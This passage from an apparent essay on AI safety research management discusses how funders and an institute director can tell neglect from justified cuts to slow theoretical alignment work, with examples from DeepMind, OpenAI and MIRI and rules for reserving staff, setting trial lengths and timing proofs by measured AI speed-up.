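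Funders have recently put more money into theory. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, with about £15 million for outside researchers, including specialists in complexity theory and game theory. Coefficient Giving's $108 million for Resolution is about 14 times what MIRI spent in its highest-spending recent year. If none of Resolution's five agent foundations researchers was already in the count of eight, they would raise it by more than half. This is good evidence that funders will pay for slow work when they expect AI to speed it up.

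Researchers may now be scarcer than funding. Africa had heard by March that Google DeepMind was struggling to fill theory posts. A field can't hire quickly when funding arrives if it trained hardly anyone while funding was short.

### Telling neglect from a justified cut

When an agenda is cut, the director could ask whether the people who cut it would still have done so if they had twenty years for the work. If they would have, they thought the agenda itself was bad. Otherwise, they thought it was too slow, and they should reconsider it when AI changes how fast the work can go.

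DeepMind's decision comes closest to a justified cut. The team had tested its main technique, published disappointing results and found simpler methods that worked as well or better. Some people thought the change was overdue. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argued in 2023 that almost anything people wanted to do with interpretability could probably be done better without it, and a commenter on the team's announcement had left interpretability off a list of research priorities years earlier. If these critics were right, a safeguard for ambitious interpretability would only have kept good researchers on it for longer. But the team tested sparse autoencoders, so its results are weaker evidence against Gao's methods. Nanda and colleagues also cite short timelines, so part of their case depends on how soon advanced AI arrives.

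OpenAI's treatment of Superalignment looks like neglect. The company turned down requests from the team before anyone could know whether the team's larger ideas worked. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a scientific reason, saying they wanted more rigorous testing of models in development and less theory about future ones. But the team had published experiments only five months earlier, and Kahn's sources told him it lacked the chips for more ambitious ones.

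MIRI's case is mixed. Its leaders dropped their 2017 programme after three years of work because they no longer believed in it, though doing so hurt their pride somewhat. They dropped agent foundations partly because they doubted the work and partly because they thought it would come too late, but they didn't publish any test that it had failed. One colleague dissented in the strategy update, arguing that research was what MIRI did best and that its theoretical experience could help regulators set standards. Agent foundations deserves another look, from MIRI or others, now that AI can prove some of its theorems.

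It also matters whether anyone else continues the work. When DeepMind's team changed course, OpenAI still had people on ambitious interpretability, and a reader of Gao's post was glad the two companies were trying different things. When MIRI let its team go, more than half the people in a tiny field lost their employer at once.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The director can stop the drift from one budget round to the next by reserving a fixed share of staff and computing power for slow work. OpenAI's pledge shows why the terms of such a promise should be written down: what it is a share of, over what period, on which hardware, for which projects, and who may change it. The team should also be able to see the accounts, so that it doesn't depend on one influential person to defend its share.

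If the institute reserves six of its 30 staff for the theory, the other 24 will need about 15 months to build a monitor that all 30 could finish in 12, assuming the work divides evenly. That delay is serious if agents are already misbehaving. The director could let the monitor team borrow theorists in an emergency, with a written date for their return, because without one the loan is likely to become a permanent cut to the theory work.

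**Success criteria that suit slow work.** Short trials can find good research directions sooner than long ones, even when good directions are slow to show results. Suppose one direction in ten is good, and a good one has a 10 percent chance of producing a sign of it in any fortnight. A team that gives each direction a month can try 13 a year and will find a good one about every four years. A team that gives each direction six months will need nearly seven years, because it spends so much time on bad ones.

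But if good directions show no results for the first three months, the team with month-long trials will never find one, while the team with six-month trials will find one about every ten years. So before setting a deadline, the director should ask how soon a good idea could produce evidence that it is good. Nanda and colleagues accept this for work such as designing new model architectures and would allow it more time. One reader of Gao's post suggested calling an agenda promising if it could lead somewhere with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour.

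In the meantime, the theorists can report which definitions they have ruled out and why, and an outside expert can check their reasoning. This takes time from people who have little to spare. It also makes failure harder to see, because a team can keep ruling out bad definitions indefinitely without getting closer to a good one. The theorists should therefore write down at the start what would persuade them to stop.

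Anyone who postpones a project should write down when it must begin. The institute's long proofs would take 12 years at today's pace, and people will need them by December 2031. The latest safe start date depends on how much AI speeds up the proofs. To calculate it, the staff should use the speed-up they have measured on a few sample proofs rather than the speed-up they expect.

| Measured speed-up | Time the proofs would take | Latest start |
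|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 years | December 2027 |
| 4 | 3 years | December 2028 |
| 6 | 2 years | December 2029 |
| 12 | 1 year | December 2030 |

If the measured speed-up is below 2.4, they should start now. This rule lets people justify waiting for better AI only while AI keeps getting measurably better at the work.

If they start on a set date, they will sometimes start too soon. Suppose they begin in December 2027 with a speed-up of 3, and six months later a new model raises it to 12. With the new model, they could have done those six months of work in six weeks, so they have wasted about four and a half months. That is a much smaller loss than finding out in 2030 that the speed-up has stuck at 4 and the proofs will be two years late. A capability level can serve as a second trigger, such as the first time a model proves three sample lemmas overnight, but it shouldn't replace the date, because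 AI may never reach that level.

The director should review the theory's funding less often than the estimates of what AI can do. A team that has to justify itself every quarter will choose problems it can finish in a quarter, and Demski's lost months show how much research time a serious review can take. The director could review the programme every two years and keep its budget fixed in between. A programme that fails soon after one review would then cost the institute almost two more years of salaries, unless the theorists reach their own stopping point first.

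At least one reviewer should come from outside the institute, and at least one should think the monitor matters more than the programme. If the reviewers close the programme, they should record whether they found it unsound or only too slow. If it was only too slow, they should also record how large a speed-up would lead them to reopen it, and the staff should measure the actual speed-up whenever a new model comes out.
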